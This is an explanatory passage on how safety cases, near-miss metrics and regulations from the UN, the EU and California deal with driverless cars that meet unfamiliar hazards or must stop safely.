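Engineers reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it drives. They look for unknown hazards through road testing, simulation and reports from the fleet, and handle any they find in the same way. They aim to make the remaining risk from both kinds acceptably small, but nobody can count the unknown hazards directly.

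Caution is especially valuable against those unknown hazards, because a car that slows for anything unfamiliar can reduce the harm from a scenario its engineers never imagined. A safety case that relies on this needs evidence that the car does slow down. To get it, a separate team could choose strange objects and keep them secret from the developers until the test. The test would still provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations made of familiar objects, such as the worker with the sign.

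UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped write, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should address. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or number of test miles. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider, and calls for an independent assessment. It also requires measurements during operation to check whether the safety case's claims are still true.

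Suppose a safety case claims that a fleet will enter a closed freeway lane no more than once a year. Two entries in a month would be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody got hurt, and the company would have to change either the safety case or the cars. Tracking these entries could expose the false claim years earlier than waiting for crashes would.

Near misses can provide a similar warning. A European Commission presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of near-miss measures on human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That measure would help detect tailgating, but it can't be used when there is no vehicle ahead, as may be the case for a car alone in a closed lane.

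The company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, which is a weakness. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its software is ready, and its cars still drove past the cones. An assessor can test the evidence for each claim but may not notice a hazard that the company left out.

### What the rules require when a car cannot go on

The new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, relies heavily on this kind of argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the regulation depends more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Safety management systems must be audited, and virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, UN News reports. The regulation requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The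 vote to adopt it took place on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations notice on 30 July began a six-month period for objections, which lasts until the end of January 2027. The regulation would be blocked only if more than a fifth of the member countries objected.

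Under the UN rules, a car that can't continue has to reach a mitigated risk condition. A British paper from September, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives five reasons for doing so: a collision, a fault, a remote shutdown, leaving the operational design domain, and a failed handover to a human. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, which describes a parallel set of UN rules, a car whose system depends on a person to take over must bring itself to a safe state if that person doesn't respond.

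It is less clear how well the car must choose its stopping place. In April, the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft did not require companies to report a car that had stopped in an unsafe location or come into conflict with other road users while stopping (GlobalAutoRegs). Regulators could then miss some of the harm that caution causes. The British paper still listed how to define the condition and how to assess its risk as open questions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

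Under EU rules in force since 2022, a car that has to stop at the edge of its domain or after a failure must do so in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. After a crash, the car must aim to stop and then aim for a minimal risk condition. This wording doesn't settle whether the car should stay where it is or pull over, the choice the Cruise car got wrong.

The duties at the edge of the domain also don't cover every situation a car isn't prepared for. A kangaroo on a clear day changes none of the conditions, such as fog or lane markings, that the EU lists for a car to recognise. The car must still respond properly to objects in its way, but it has to handle critical situations only if they are "reasonably foreseeable". The EU also defines unreasonable risk as a higher "overall level of risk" than a manually driven vehicle has in comparable situations. The word "overall"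 suggests an average, which could hide a serious weakness in one rare situation.

Few cars can use these rules so far. A manufacturer may register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU, and the March 2026 amendment prepares to lift that limit only for automated parking.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless cars in 2018. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves in areas outside their declared domain. State law separately requires that a car be able to stop completely if its technology fails and no operator takes over.

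Manufacturers of ordinary-sized cars must also complete 50,000 test miles at each stage before deployment. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the required safety case, which must cover AI safety and the safety of the intended function, the subject of ISO 21448.

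California's rules are unusual in collecting evidence of too much caution as well as too little. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The department can limit a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it drives. In November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

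The EU's performance requirements don't set a level of measured uncertainty at which a car must slow down or stop. Manufacturers have to describe the "uncertainty of the results" of their safety tests, but this is different from the uncertainty a car measures while driving. The published accounts of the UN regulation don't mention such a level either, and California's safety-case requirement lists AI safety as a subject but gives no number for it.

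Regulators could test how a car behaves around unfamiliar objects. They could put one on a test road, measure the car's speed as it gets close, and check whether it could still stop in time. They could also run the car past harmless oddities, such as a plastic bag or a puddle, and count how often it brakes hard. A fixed limit on disagreement between the models in an ensemble would be hard to justify, because the amount of disagreement depends partly on how engineers set up the ensemble, and a company could meet the limit by building models that rarely disagree.
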